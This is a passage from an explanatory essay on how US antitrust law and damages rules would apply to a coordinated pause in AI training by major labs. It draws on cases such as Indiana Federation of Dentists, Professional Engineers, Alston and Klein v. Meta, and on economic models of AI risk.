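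A pause also changes the calculation, because the labs gain from spending less on training, not from charging more. With 50 million subscribers and a margin of $12 a month on each, they make $7.2 billion a year before research costs. If pausing saves them $1 billion a year, they can lose 14 percent of their subscribers before the pause becomes unprofitable. If training becomes more expensive and pausing saves them $3 billion a year, they can lose 42 percent.

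### How outside supply limits the labs

William Landes and Richard Posner (1981), in *Market Power in Antitrust Cases*, derived a formula for the power of a leading seller that faces smaller competitors. Applied to a group of labs that set prices together, it is:

Markup as a share of price = S ÷ (D + E × (1 − S))

S is the group's market share, and D is the market-wide elasticity of demand. E is the elasticity of outside supply, the percentage by which outside firms increase output when the price rises 1 percent. A larger markup means more market power.

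The table uses a demand elasticity of 1.1, in line with the short-run estimate discussed in connection with *Bryant*.

| Outsiders' response to a 1% price increase | Markup if the labs have 80% of the market | Markup if the labs have 50% |
|---|---|---|
| They can't expand | 73% | 45% |
| They expand by 1% | 62% | 31% |
| They expand by 5% | 38% | 14% |

A group with 80 percent of the market could have less power than one with 50 percent if its competitors can expand much more easily. This would help labs facing open-weight models argue that they have less market power, since any cloud company with spare chips can offer such a model. A chip shortage would make it harder for outsiders to expand, as it did for DeepSeek in February 2025.

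Landes and Posner also argued that if a foreign company already sells some of its output in the domestic market, courts should count all of its output, because it could redirect the rest there. This argument would favor counting DeepSeek's Chinese business, but it is less convincing where security bans or export controls prevent a company from redirecting much of its output.

The formula's main weakness here is that it treats all the products as identical. A cloud company can add servers for an open-weight model in weeks, but that doesn't help a customer whose work the model can't do. The markup also has to cover the cost of training, so a high markup doesn't by itself show that customers pay too much. And the labs in *Buist* may still compete on price.

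### A pause with rivals four months behind

In the earlier example of a delay, a year of progress makes a model worth $5 a month more to each subscriber. If all progress stops for six months, each subscriber loses a total of $7.50 during the pause.

Now suppose that rivals outside the agreement are four months behind when the pause starts, keep improving at the old rate, and cost nothing to switch to. They are no help at first, because the paused models are still better. After four months they draw level, and subscribers then switch to them. From that point subscribers are always four months behind where competition would have put them, which costs them $1.67 a month. Their loss in any month is:

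Monthly loss = ($5 ÷ 12) × (months since the pause began, or 4, whichever is smaller)

Over six months, subscribers lose $3.33 before the rivals catch up and $3.33 afterward, or about $6.70 in total. That is only 11 percent less than they would lose without rivals. Over 24 months, they lose $3.33 and then $1.67 a month for 20 months, or about $37 in total, compared with $120 without rivals.

This changes if the rivals start further behind, or if they slow down because they have nobody to learn from:

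| Rivals outside the agreement | Loss per subscriber, six-month pause | Loss per subscriber, 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| None, or they stop too | $7.50 | $120 |
| Four months behind, full speed | $6.70 | $37 |
| Seven months behind, full speed | $7.50 | $60 |
| Four months behind, half speed | $7.50 | $93 |
| Seven months behind, half speed | $7.50 | $110 |

Rivals that start four months behind and advance at half speed need eight months to catch up, so they don't reduce the loss from a six-month pause. In a 24-month pause, they reduce it by less than a quarter. If rivals can only copy, they can match the paused models but not surpass them, and subscribers lose the full $120 unless the copies are cheaper.

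Real customers also face some obstacles to switching. In a six-month pause, switching to the rivals saves each subscriber only 83 cents, which is hardly worth opening a new account for. In a 24-month pause, it saves $83. If security rules or contracts prevent half the subscribers from switching, the average loss over 24 months is about $78 instead of $37.

Rivals matter more after a short pause if the labs don't catch up when it ends. In the earlier example, labs that stayed six months behind after a six-month pause cost each subscriber $52.50 over two years. With rivals four months behind and still improving at full speed, that falls to about $37, because subscribers never have to use a model more than four months behind. In *Buist*, DeepSeek and Kimi would therefore help the defendants little in a case about a few months' delay, but much more if the subscribers claimed for years of lost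 progress and the rivals could keep improving on their own.

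## Harm without market shares, and safety as a benefit: the engineers and dentists cases (1978, 1986)

The FTC lost its case against Meta because it could not prove monopoly power. A plaintiff challenging an AI pause might avoid most of that argument, because in a 1986 case about dentists the Supreme Court accepted proof that an agreement had actually hurt customers in place of a detailed market study. The labs would answer that a pause makes people safer, but a 1978 case about engineers is a precedent against that defense.

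### X-rays in Indiana

In the 1970s dental insurers tried to control costs by paying only for the cheapest adequate treatment. They asked dentists for X-rays to check what a patient needed. Many dentists saw this as a threat to their independence and income. The Indiana Dental Association, which included about 85 percent of the state's practicing dentists, persuaded many of them to pledge not to send X-rays. When the association began to worry about antitrust law, a smaller group founded the Indiana Federation of Dentists and forbade its members to submit X-rays with claims.

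The Federation had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette. For years insurers in those areas could not get the X-rays they asked for. Insurers could send someone to look at the X-rays in the dentist's office, but this was far too expensive.

The FTC ordered the Federation to stop. An appeals court threw out the order because the FTC had not precisely defined a market, shown that the Federation had power in it, or found that anyone paid more for dental care. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously restored the order in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). The justices reasoned that judges study markets and market power to find out whether an agreement could harm competition, so they have less need to when the harm has already happened.

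The FTC did not have to prove higher prices either, because the dentists had withheld something their customers wanted. The justices added that even if the X-rays were useless to the insurers, the dentists had no right to decide that for them.

The FTC still needed evidence of what competition would have produced. Newsletters showed that Indiana dentists expected competition to push their colleagues to cooperate with insurers, and insurers in other states had little trouble getting X-rays. The justices also took some account of the market, noting that Federation members were a large majority of the dentists in both areas and that people usually choose a dentist close to home.

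### What later cases added

The U.S. Supreme Court required a fuller analysis in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). The association's rules effectively stopped members from advertising low fees, across-the-board discounts or the quality of their work. The FTC and the Ninth Circuit had condemned the rules after an abbreviated review, known as a "quick look". The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this review was insufficient. It reasoned that patients know much less about dentistry than dentists do and can't easily check what an advertisement promises, so banning vague claims might conceivably help competition. On reconsideration, the Ninth Circuit ruled for the association.

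The rules plainly reduced advertising, but the majority thought the lower court should also have asked whether patients got less dental care. A plaintiff challenging an AI pause could make the same mistake by counting canceled training runs without showing that models were worse or came later.

*California Dental* did not overrule the Indiana case. The Federalist Society article *Narrow Victory for Dentists in Supreme Court Has Limited Significance* points out that courts can still condemn some agreements under the rule of reason without proof of market power.

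In *Ohio v. American Express*, the government argued that it did not need to define a market, because it had direct evidence that American Express had raised the fees it charged shops. The majority disagreed, but a footnote limited its reasoning to "vertical" agreements, such as those between a card company and the shops that accept its cards. These agreements often do no harm unless the company imposing them has market power. The Indiana dentists were competitors who had agreed not to compete in some way, so the Court had not needed to define their market precisely.

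A pause is also an agreement among competitors, so it falls on the same side of that line as the dentists' agreement. But the main text of the opinion says more broadly that courts usually need an accurate market definition to apply the rule of reason. The lawyer Elai Katz suggests that this arguably applies beyond vertical agreements, so a careful plaintiff would propose at least a rough market definition.

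### Direct evidence against a pause

The plaintiff could still use this approach if there were strong open-weight rivals, but might have little harm to prove. If customers can get the same improvement elsewhere at the same price, the pause barely harms them. Proof that customers went without the improvement would show that the rivals were not good enough substitutes, whatever their market share.

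Suppose four labs finish new models in January and agree to hold them back until July. An expert gives each model 1,000 programming tasks. Each unreleased model completes 700, each of the labs' current models 500, and the best outside model 600. Customers who stay with the labs get 200 fewer tasks done than they would have with the new models, and those who switch to the outside model get 100 fewer. Even the smaller loss is direct evidence that quality fell below the competitive level. If the outside model also completed 700, the plaintiff would have to explain why customers didn't use it.

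As in *Buist*, release plans would be the best evidence of when the new models would have come out under competition, especially alongside messages in which managers worried about a rival releasing first. Those messages would serve the same purpose as the dentists' newsletters. Requests from business customers for the delayed models would help show that people wanted them.

A general slowdown in research would be much harder to prove this way. The FTC could compare Indiana with other states, but the labs sell the same models everywhere, so a pause would affect the whole country. The nearest equivalent is developers outside the agreement, but they have different computers, staff and budgets. A court might also find a delay of several weeks too brief, since the Indiana harm had lasted for years.

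Rapid progress would also help the labs. American Express raised its fees by an average of 0.09 percent of the purchase price between 2005 and 2010, but the number of card transactions grew by 30 percent between 2008 and 2013. The Court would not infer harm from higher prices while output was growing, without evidence that prices were above the competitive level or that output was restricted. Visa and Mastercard had also raised fees at shops that did not take American Express, which suggested that the increases had another cause. AI labs would point to growing use and better models, and to any slowdown among developers that never joined the pause.

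Most plaintiffs fail at this stage. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court cited a group of professors who found that, since 1977, courts had decided 809 of 897 rule of reason cases because the plaintiff had not shown substantial harm to competition.

Subscribers who got past this stage and wanted damages would still have to put a value on the 100 or 200 lost jobs in the example.

### The engineers' safety defense

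The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of whom worked as consultants designing bridges, factories and other structures. Its code of ethics barred members from quoting a price until the client had chosen an engineer. The government sued in 1972. The society argued that engineers who had to compete on price would cut corners and endanger the public.

The trial judge banned the practice without deciding whether competition led to dangerous work. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that he didn't need to. Under the rule of reason, judges ask only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, because Congress has already decided that competition is good for the public. The justices called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman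 Act".

They also noticed that the defense helped prove the government's case, because the rule could protect the public only if it kept fees higher than they would otherwise have been. AI labs have the same problem. To argue that a pause makes people safer by slowing the development of more capable models, they must concede that it slows development.

The justices left clients and engineers free to be cautious on their own. A client could choose an engineer on reputation alone, and an engineer could refuse to quote a price before understanding the job. The society's mistake was to impose one view of the risks on every client. By this reasoning, a lab can hold back its own model but can't agree with its rivals to all hold back theirs.

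Two justices, Harry Blackmun and William Rehnquist, were less sure that only benefits to competition should count. They still voted against the society because its rule was much too broad and applied even to clients who gave every engineer full details of a project. Theirs was a minority view, but under it a pause that began when a model failed a particular safety test would be easier to defend than a general limit on training.

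### Safety as part of the product

The labs could reply that safety is part of what their customers pay for. A chatbot that leaks its users' data is a worse chatbot, so a pause that prevents leaks might improve quality. In the engineers case, the Supreme Court agreed that safety is part of what buyers bargain for, listing it alongside quality, service and durability. But the Court assumed that competition generally improves all four, so it reached the opposite conclusion from the labs.

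The reply is more useful for estimating the loss. Suppose the next model would be worth $5 a month more to a subscriber if it worked perfectly, but its faults would cost them $2 a month in leaked data and deleted files. Without a pause, the lab would release it now and take a year to fix the faults. With a six-month pause, the lab would release it later with the faults already fixed.

An expert who ignored the faults would put the loss at $30, or $5 a month for six months. But the model that competition would have delivered was worth only $3 a month more at first, so the correct figure is $18. A judge can make this correction without excusing the agreement, because it only values the missing product accurately.

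Over the following six months, the subscriber gains $2 a month from having the repaired model sooner, or $12 in total, which reduces the net loss to $6. The labs would find this $12 harder to claim, because they would be asking the court to count a benefit of the agreement itself. They would have to show that they could not have fixed the faults as quickly while competing.

They might argue that competition doesn't reward safety when customers can't judge it. *California Dental* gives this some support, since the majority accepted that patients' lack of knowledge might justify restrictions on advertising. But that reasoning fits an agreement to publish test results in a common format better than an agreement to delay models, because published results let customers compare the risks and choose for themselves.

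### Harm to people who buy nothing

A different reply is that the worst AI accidents would hurt people who never chose the product. Competition encourages a lab to protect its subscribers, who can leave, but gives it much less reason to protect a hospital that someone else's AI agent attacks. Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins after a failed test.

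This is the labs' best economic argument. But the danger in the engineers case also fell partly on outsiders, since a badly designed bridge can kill people who had no part in hiring the engineer. The justices recognized that cars, drugs and aircraft parts could harm "the public at large", and they thought an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. An AI catastrophe could be far larger than a bridge collapse, and a lab might not have enough money to compensate the victims. That makes a strong case for legislation, but the Court has given judges little room to create the exception themselves.

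In an AI case, the labs could not count benefits to people outside the market because of the same limit that kept smog victims from recovering damages from Detroit's automakers.

### What courts accept as a benefit

The Supreme Court confirmed its position in *Alston*, in which college athletes challenged limits on what colleges could give them. The NCAA, which runs college sports, asked for more lenient antitrust treatment because it served higher education. The justices refused, citing the engineers case and a 1990 decision against defense lawyers who had jointly refused court appointments until the government paid them more. They said that an industry that thinks it deserves an exception has to ask Congress.

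The NCAA did better with the argument that fans like college sports partly because the players are not professionals. The trial judge accepted that unlimited cash payments might reduce demand, so she left some limits in place. She struck down the limits on paying for tutoring or graduate school because she found no such risk there. Part of her evidence was that earlier increases in what athletes received had not driven fans away. The NCAA's economist had studied demand by interviewing people the NCAA's lawyers had chosen.

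AI labs could try a similar argument. Companies that don't trust AI agents with their files might buy more of these agents if the industry agreed on better safeguards. The labs would need evidence that customers would buy more because of the pause, not just because each lab had improved its own security.

The plaintiff could still win by showing that a substantially less restrictive agreement would work as well. The labs would not have to prove that they chose the least restrictive agreement possible, since *Alston* gives businesses some latitude. But if shared safety tests and incident reports would attract the same customers, a ban on larger training runs would be hard to justify.

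If the court accepts no benefit at all, the Ninth Circuit's extra step of balancing harm against benefit would have nothing to weigh against the harm, so the plaintiff could establish a violation without showing how large the harm was.

### The experts' disagreement

Experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November 2026 survey disagreed on the right response. One objected to letting agencies or courts weigh safety against lost competition, partly because the engineers case arguably forbids it. This contributor feared that other social goals would then be weighed the same way, but still wanted guidance. Another thought existing law could handle legitimate cooperation but warned that industries had often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

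Others wanted no special treatment. One preferred direct regulation of frontier models because the major developers had shown they could not be trusted to control the risks. Another thought a standard-setting body could handle safety under current law. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The contributors were anonymous and the Chamber did not publish a count, so the survey shows a range of opinion but not how common each view is.

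### An economist's net estimate

An economist who wanted to know whether a pause was worthwhile would include effects that antitrust law leaves out:

| Effect of the pause | Subscribers' legal claim | Economist's net estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers wait for a better model | Adds to the loss | Adds to the loss |
| They avoid faults in that model | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss |
| Patients wait longer for a drug that the model would have helped to find | Ignored | Adds to the loss |
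| Fewer accidents harm people who buy nothing | Ignored | Reduces the loss |
| Labs spend less on training | Ignored | Reduces the loss |

Leaving aside the patients and the labs' savings, the calculation is:

Net loss = subscribers' loss − (reduction in the chance of an accident × cost of the accident)

In the earlier example of a six-month halt, subscribers lost between $375 million and $2.6 billion over two years. The pause would offset that loss if it reduced the chance of a $100 billion accident by between 0.4 and 2.6 percentage points, or the chance of a $1 trillion accident by a tenth as much. Nobody can measure such probabilities reliably, so the net estimate could easily be a large gain or a large loss. The legal estimate avoids this problem because it leaves out most of the accident risk.

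Charles Jones (2024) considers the most extreme accident in *The AI Dilemma*. In a simple version of his model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent annual chance of human extinction. People must decide how many years to use it before stopping for good. They should stop when:

Value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ annual risk

The right-hand side is 10. Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. If the satisfaction people get from consumption rises with its logarithm, that ratio increases by 0.1 a year and reaches 10 after 40 years. By then people are about 55 times richer but have faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster (relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after about four and a half years. If the annual risk is 2 percent,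 the right-hand side falls to 5 and they should never start.

These results support a permanent stop more directly than a pause. If AI is just as dangerous when work resumes, the pause has only postponed the danger. A pause helps if researchers use the time to reduce the risk or learn more about it.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) models the adoption of a technology that speeds up growth but might cause a disaster. They assume that a more productive technology would do more damage, and that industries may be unable to switch back after a disaster. As time passes without one, people become more confident that the technology is safe, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster. When the damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly.

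Companies in this model adopt too quickly if some of the harm from a disaster falls on others. That supports some kind of restraint, but restricting adoption is different from halting development. A government could keep a new AI system out of power stations while letting programmers use it, whereas a halt to training delays it for both. And if people discover a system's dangers mainly by using it, holding it back could also slow the learning that makes delay worthwhile.

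Neither model shows that rival labs would choose the right speed for themselves. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) examines how a regulator should control a developer without knowing how the developer will learn about the risks. The policy with the best worst-case result combines a fixed tax on risky research with a strict limit on experiments. A pause agreement might include a similar limit, but the labs would set it themselves, pay no tax and keep the money they saved on training.

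## Putting a figure on damages: Klein v. Meta

An economist advising a government could estimate the cost of a pause as a wide range, but subscribers seeking damages need a specific amount and an expert the judge will allow to defend it. In *Klein v. Meta*, Facebook users relied on a respected economist who said competition would have forced Meta to pay each of them $5 a month. They lost because he couldn't show that Meta would have paid them anything.

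### The $5 payment

Maximilian Klein and Sarah Grabert sued Meta in 2020, separately from the FTC. They alleged that the company had misled people about how much data Facebook collected, and that this kept rivals with better privacy from winning users. They wanted to represent everyone in the United States who used a Facebook profile between December 2016 and December 2020.

Their economist, Nicholas Economides, had to find a loss for people who had paid nothing. Expert Witness Profiler's *Economics Expert Witness' Opinions Cannot be the Basis for Finding Antitrust Injury* (2025) breaks his argument into five steps:

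1. Meta competes on price and quality.
2. Without the deception, rivals would have put more pressure on Meta over privacy.
3. Meta would have responded by competing on price instead of quality.
4. Prices can fall below zero, so a company with a free product can still cut its price by paying people to use it.
5. Meta would therefore have paid its users instead of collecting less data.

At $5 a month for 48 months, each user would get $240. The total came to $52.8 billion, which implies about 220 million users. Tripling that total would have given $158.4 billion.

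Judge James Donato accepted that prices can be negative in theory but rejected the third step, because Meta and its rivals had always competed by improving their products and had never paid their users. Economides pointed to research projects in which Meta bought people's data, but those payments were not for using Facebook. He also cited four internal proposals. Two concerned data that Meta could not or did not get through Facebook, and one was a response to a new privacy prompt on iPhones. The fourth did involve paying users for their data, but Meta turned it down.

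Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. In January 2025 Donato excluded Economides' opinion on injury and refused to certify a class. In September he ruled for Meta on the remaining individual claims without a trial, writing that the exclusion "guts plaintiffs' case", as Courthouse News' *Judge sides with Meta in antitrust action* (2025) reports.

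The users have appealed, arguing that a jury should have decided whether Economides was right. Meta replies that it responded to Snapchat and TikTok by adding similar features, not by paying users, and that Economides never justified paying the same $5 to people who barely use Facebook (MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims*). The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to two defense lawyers writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). They concede that the Ninth Circuit may well reverse, since it has been more willing than Donato to approve a class before an expert's model is finished.

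A British claim against Meta, worth about £3 billion, relies on a similar but-for world. Meta says it would never have paid, so the claimants asked to add "user damages", based on the fee the two sides would have agreed in a hypothetical negotiation. The Court of Appeal allowed the addition in July 2026 (Fountain Court Chambers' *The Court of Appeal rejects Meta's attempt to exclude the remedy* (2026)), and the trial is due in 2028 (MLex's *Meta loses UK appeal fight to cut 'user damages'* (2026)). This remedy compensates people when someone uses their property without permission. AI subscribers would struggle to use it, because a pause would not take anything they already own.

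Donato's reasoning helps AI subscribers argue for a but-for world with better models at the same $20 price, because AI labs were already competing heavily on quality. A $15 subscription would be harder to defend, because the standard price has barely moved since 2023. An expert who chooses better models still has to put a dollar value on them, and would also need release plans that a lab had approved and staffed. A slide about a model the lab might build someday would be as weak as Meta's rejected proposals.

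### Rules for a damages claim

In *Brunswick*, the Supreme Court held that antitrust plaintiffs can recover damages only for losses that result from harm to competition. Brunswick, which made bowling equipment, took over bowling centers that had failed to pay for it. Rival centers sued for the profits they would have made if those centers had closed. The Court rejected the claim because the rivals had lost that money to competition. A subscriber who gets a worse model for the same price meets this test, but one whose private data leaks while the labs are sharing safety tests probably would not, even if the agreement led to the leak.

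The damages estimate must also match the violation. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), cable subscribers around Philadelphia gave four explanations for Comcast's high prices. The trial judge let them pursue only one as a class, that Comcast had deterred other companies from building competing networks. Their expert's estimate of about $876 million covered all four, so the Supreme Court threw out the class. A damages expert in an AI case could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a court decides that the labs illegally agreed to limit training but legally shared security tests. An expert who measured the whole slowdown would wrongly include delays caused by the tests and by OpenAI's own pauses.

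Once a plaintiff has proved some loss, courts require less certainty about its amount, as *Story Parchment* established. In *Bigelow v. RKO* (1946), another case about delay, film distributors and cinema chains had conspired to make an independent Chicago cinema wait for new films. Its owners compared its receipts with those of a nearby competitor, which had taken in about $116,000 more, and with its own earlier receipts, which had been about $126,000 higher. The Supreme Court upheld the jury's award of $120,000, reasoning that wrongdoers should bear the risk of the uncertainty they created.

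This tolerance didn't help the Facebook users, because Donato doubted whether they had lost any payment at all. In *Buist*, the same tolerance would let a jury choose between estimates of $3 and $5 a month, but only after proof that the agreement delayed a model.

*Illinois Brick* limits federal damages to direct purchasers, and it isn't always obvious who they are. The Supreme Court held in *Apple v. Pepper* (2019) that iPhone owners buy apps directly from Apple. AI labs might therefore argue that people who subscribe through Apple's store are Apple's customers, not theirs. A business that gets Claude through Amazon's cloud could face the same objection. Many states, including California, let indirect purchasers sue under state law. A software developer that buys directly from a lab can generally claim the whole overcharge under *Hanover Shoe v. United Shoe Machinery* (1968), even if it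 passed the cost on to its own customers.

### Buyers who lose different amounts

Meta's objection to a flat $5 would apply with even more force to AI subscribers, some of whom might lose nothing. Suppose a class of 100 people looks like this:

| Type of subscriber | Number | Monthly loss per person | Total monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers who use the best model all day | 10 | $20 | $200 |
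| Occasional users | 60 | $1 | $60 |
| People who would not notice the new model | 20 | $0 | $0 |
| People who prefer the old model | 10 | −$2 (a gain) | −$20 |

The average loss is $2.40. Paying everyone that amount would overcompensate 90 people and give the programmers only 12 percent of what they lost.

In October 2025, a judge in the same court as *Buist* ended a class action by iPhone users, partly because their experts could not reliably identify who had suffered a loss. That ruling is also on appeal. The Ninth Circuit has said a class may include some uninjured people, but such people make up 30 percent of the class in the example.

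An expert could avoid the problem by arguing that competition would have cut every subscriber's bill by the same amount. That would suit a class action, but the expert would have to explain why the companies would have competed on price, the question on which the Facebook users lost.

Developers who pay per token have detailed bills, so an expert can measure their use much more accurately than a subscriber's. Their losses from a pause would still vary. A company that sorts millions of emails may care only about the price of a fixed level of capability, while one that builds coding tools may need the best model available. A start-up whose software makes up for a weakness in current models could gain from a pause, because the next model might have made its product unnecessary.

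Large businesses often negotiate their own prices, so list prices are a poor guide to what they paid. Some may also prefer stable models. A bank that has to retest its software whenever a model changes would save money if releases slowed. However, the bank doesn't have to retest for a new release if the lab keeps the old model available, so an expert should check how quickly each lab retires its models before subtracting these savings from the damages.

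Free users have no overcharge to claim, so they are in much the same position as the Facebook users. They would have to argue that competition would have led companies to pay them, or that a worse free service is an injury to their property.

Giving each group its own class and damages model would make sense, but a smaller class leaves less money for expensive experts, and even a class of only $20 subscribers would include both the programmers and the occasional users.

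### Benchmarks and price tiers

An expert might prefer not to ask people what they think a better model is worth. *Bigelow* suggests comparing the affected product with the same product before the agreement, or with a similar product that the agreement didn't cover.

Suppose that when a pause begins, a $20 monthly subscription handles 100 tasks a month well enough to be useful. That number grew by 20 percent in the previous six months but grows by only 12 percent in the next six, reaching 112 tasks instead of 120. A developer outside the agreement also slows down slightly, so the expert attributes two of the eight missing tasks to causes that affected everyone. That leaves a but-for figure of 118 tasks. At $20 for 118 tasks, 112 tasks should have cost $18.98, so the subscriber overpaid by about $1 a month.

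This calculation uses records and tests that the other side can check, which would help it satisfy Rule 702. But its result depends heavily on the benchmark chosen. The expert would attribute too little harm to the agreement if the outside developer slowed down because it had no better model to learn from, and too much if progress was unusually fast just before the pause.

The price gap between model tiers is even easier to find. If a lab charges $10 a month more for a better model, the people who pay it presumably value the improvement at $10 a month or more. The expert could use that figure as the value of a delayed model that offers a similar improvement.

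A new model often replaces an old one at the same price, so subscribers benefit but there is no price gap to measure. Many plans also bundle better models with higher usage limits, so the price gap between tiers reflects both. That gap is therefore useful mainly as a check on an estimate from another method.

### Anthropic's usage limits

The most expensive Claude plans are an example of tiers that differ mainly in usage. In June 2026 the law firms Vaca Daffan and Conn Law filed the *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026) for Karl Kahn, a subscriber in Washington, DC. Anthropic had advertised its Max plans as offering "5x or 20x more usage" than its Pro plan. Kahn alleges that subscribers got much less, based on emails that Anthropic sent to customers in July 2025 about new weekly limits. Most users could expect these hours with the Sonnet 4 model:

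| Plan | Monthly price | Hours per week | Advertised usage compared with Pro | Usage according to the emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $17–20 | 40–80 | | |
| Max 5x | $100 | 140–280 | 5 times | 3.5 times |
| Max 20x | $200 | 240–480 | 20 times | 6 times |

Someone on the $200 plan therefore got 30 percent of the advertised usage. If the loss is 70 percent of the price, it comes to $140 a month. An expert could instead value the usage at Pro's $20 rate. Six times the Pro allowance would then be worth $120, and the loss would be $80. At the rate Max 5x subscribers actually paid, the usage would be worth about $171 and the loss would be about $29.

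These estimates differ by a factor of five, but all of them come from Anthropic's own prices, advertisements and emails, so nobody has to guess how a model that doesn't exist would have performed. In *Buist*, the labs never promised subscribers a certain amount of progress, so the expert has no advertised figure like "20x" to use. Kahn also doesn't have to prove an agreement among rivals, because he is suing over misleading advertising under California law.

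His case still has weaknesses. The proposed class includes people who subscribed from April 2025, before Anthropic announced the weekly limits. Only the emails to Max subscribers gave hours for a second model, Opus 4, so all three plans can be compared directly only on Sonnet 4. Anthropic says it "never promised" fixed usage rates, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. The magistrate judge let the main claims proceed on November 6 and called the advertising "plausibly misleading" (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*). The judge has not decided whether anyone lost money, or how much.

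### From $52.50 to $157.50

In the earlier example of a six-month halt, each subscriber lost $52.50 over 24 months because the labs never caught up. Under the Clayton Act, the court would triple this:

$52.50 × 3 = $157.50

Tripling would raise the total for 50 million subscribers from about $2.6 billion to $7.9 billion, plus the subscribers' legal fees. Each lab could be liable for the whole amount. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that a company that pays antitrust damages can't make the other participants contribute. Courts subtract settlements only after tripling the damages, so if three labs settled for $1 billion in total, the fourth could still owe $6.9 billion. This gives each lab a strong reason to settle early, even if it doubts the expert's figure.

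A defendant would probably first attack the assumption that the agreement caused the whole delay. If each lab would have slowed down just as much by itself, subscribers would get nothing. The defendant would next attack the assumption that a year of progress is worth $5 a month, because no study supports that figure and the judge could exclude the estimate before trial. The labs would also argue that they caught up quickly and that subscribers could have switched to rivals.

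The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the example | Loss per subscriber | After tripling |
|---|---|---|
| None | $52.50 | $157.50 |
| The labs' own decisions explain half the gap | $26.25 | $78.75 |
| A year of progress is worth $2 a month | $21.00 | $63.00 |
| The labs catch up as soon as the pause ends | $7.50 | $22.50 |
| Rivals start four months behind and keep improving | about $37 | about $110 |

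If the labs won the arguments about their own decisions, the value of progress, and the speed of recovery, the loss would fall to $1.50 per subscriber, or $4.50 after tripling.
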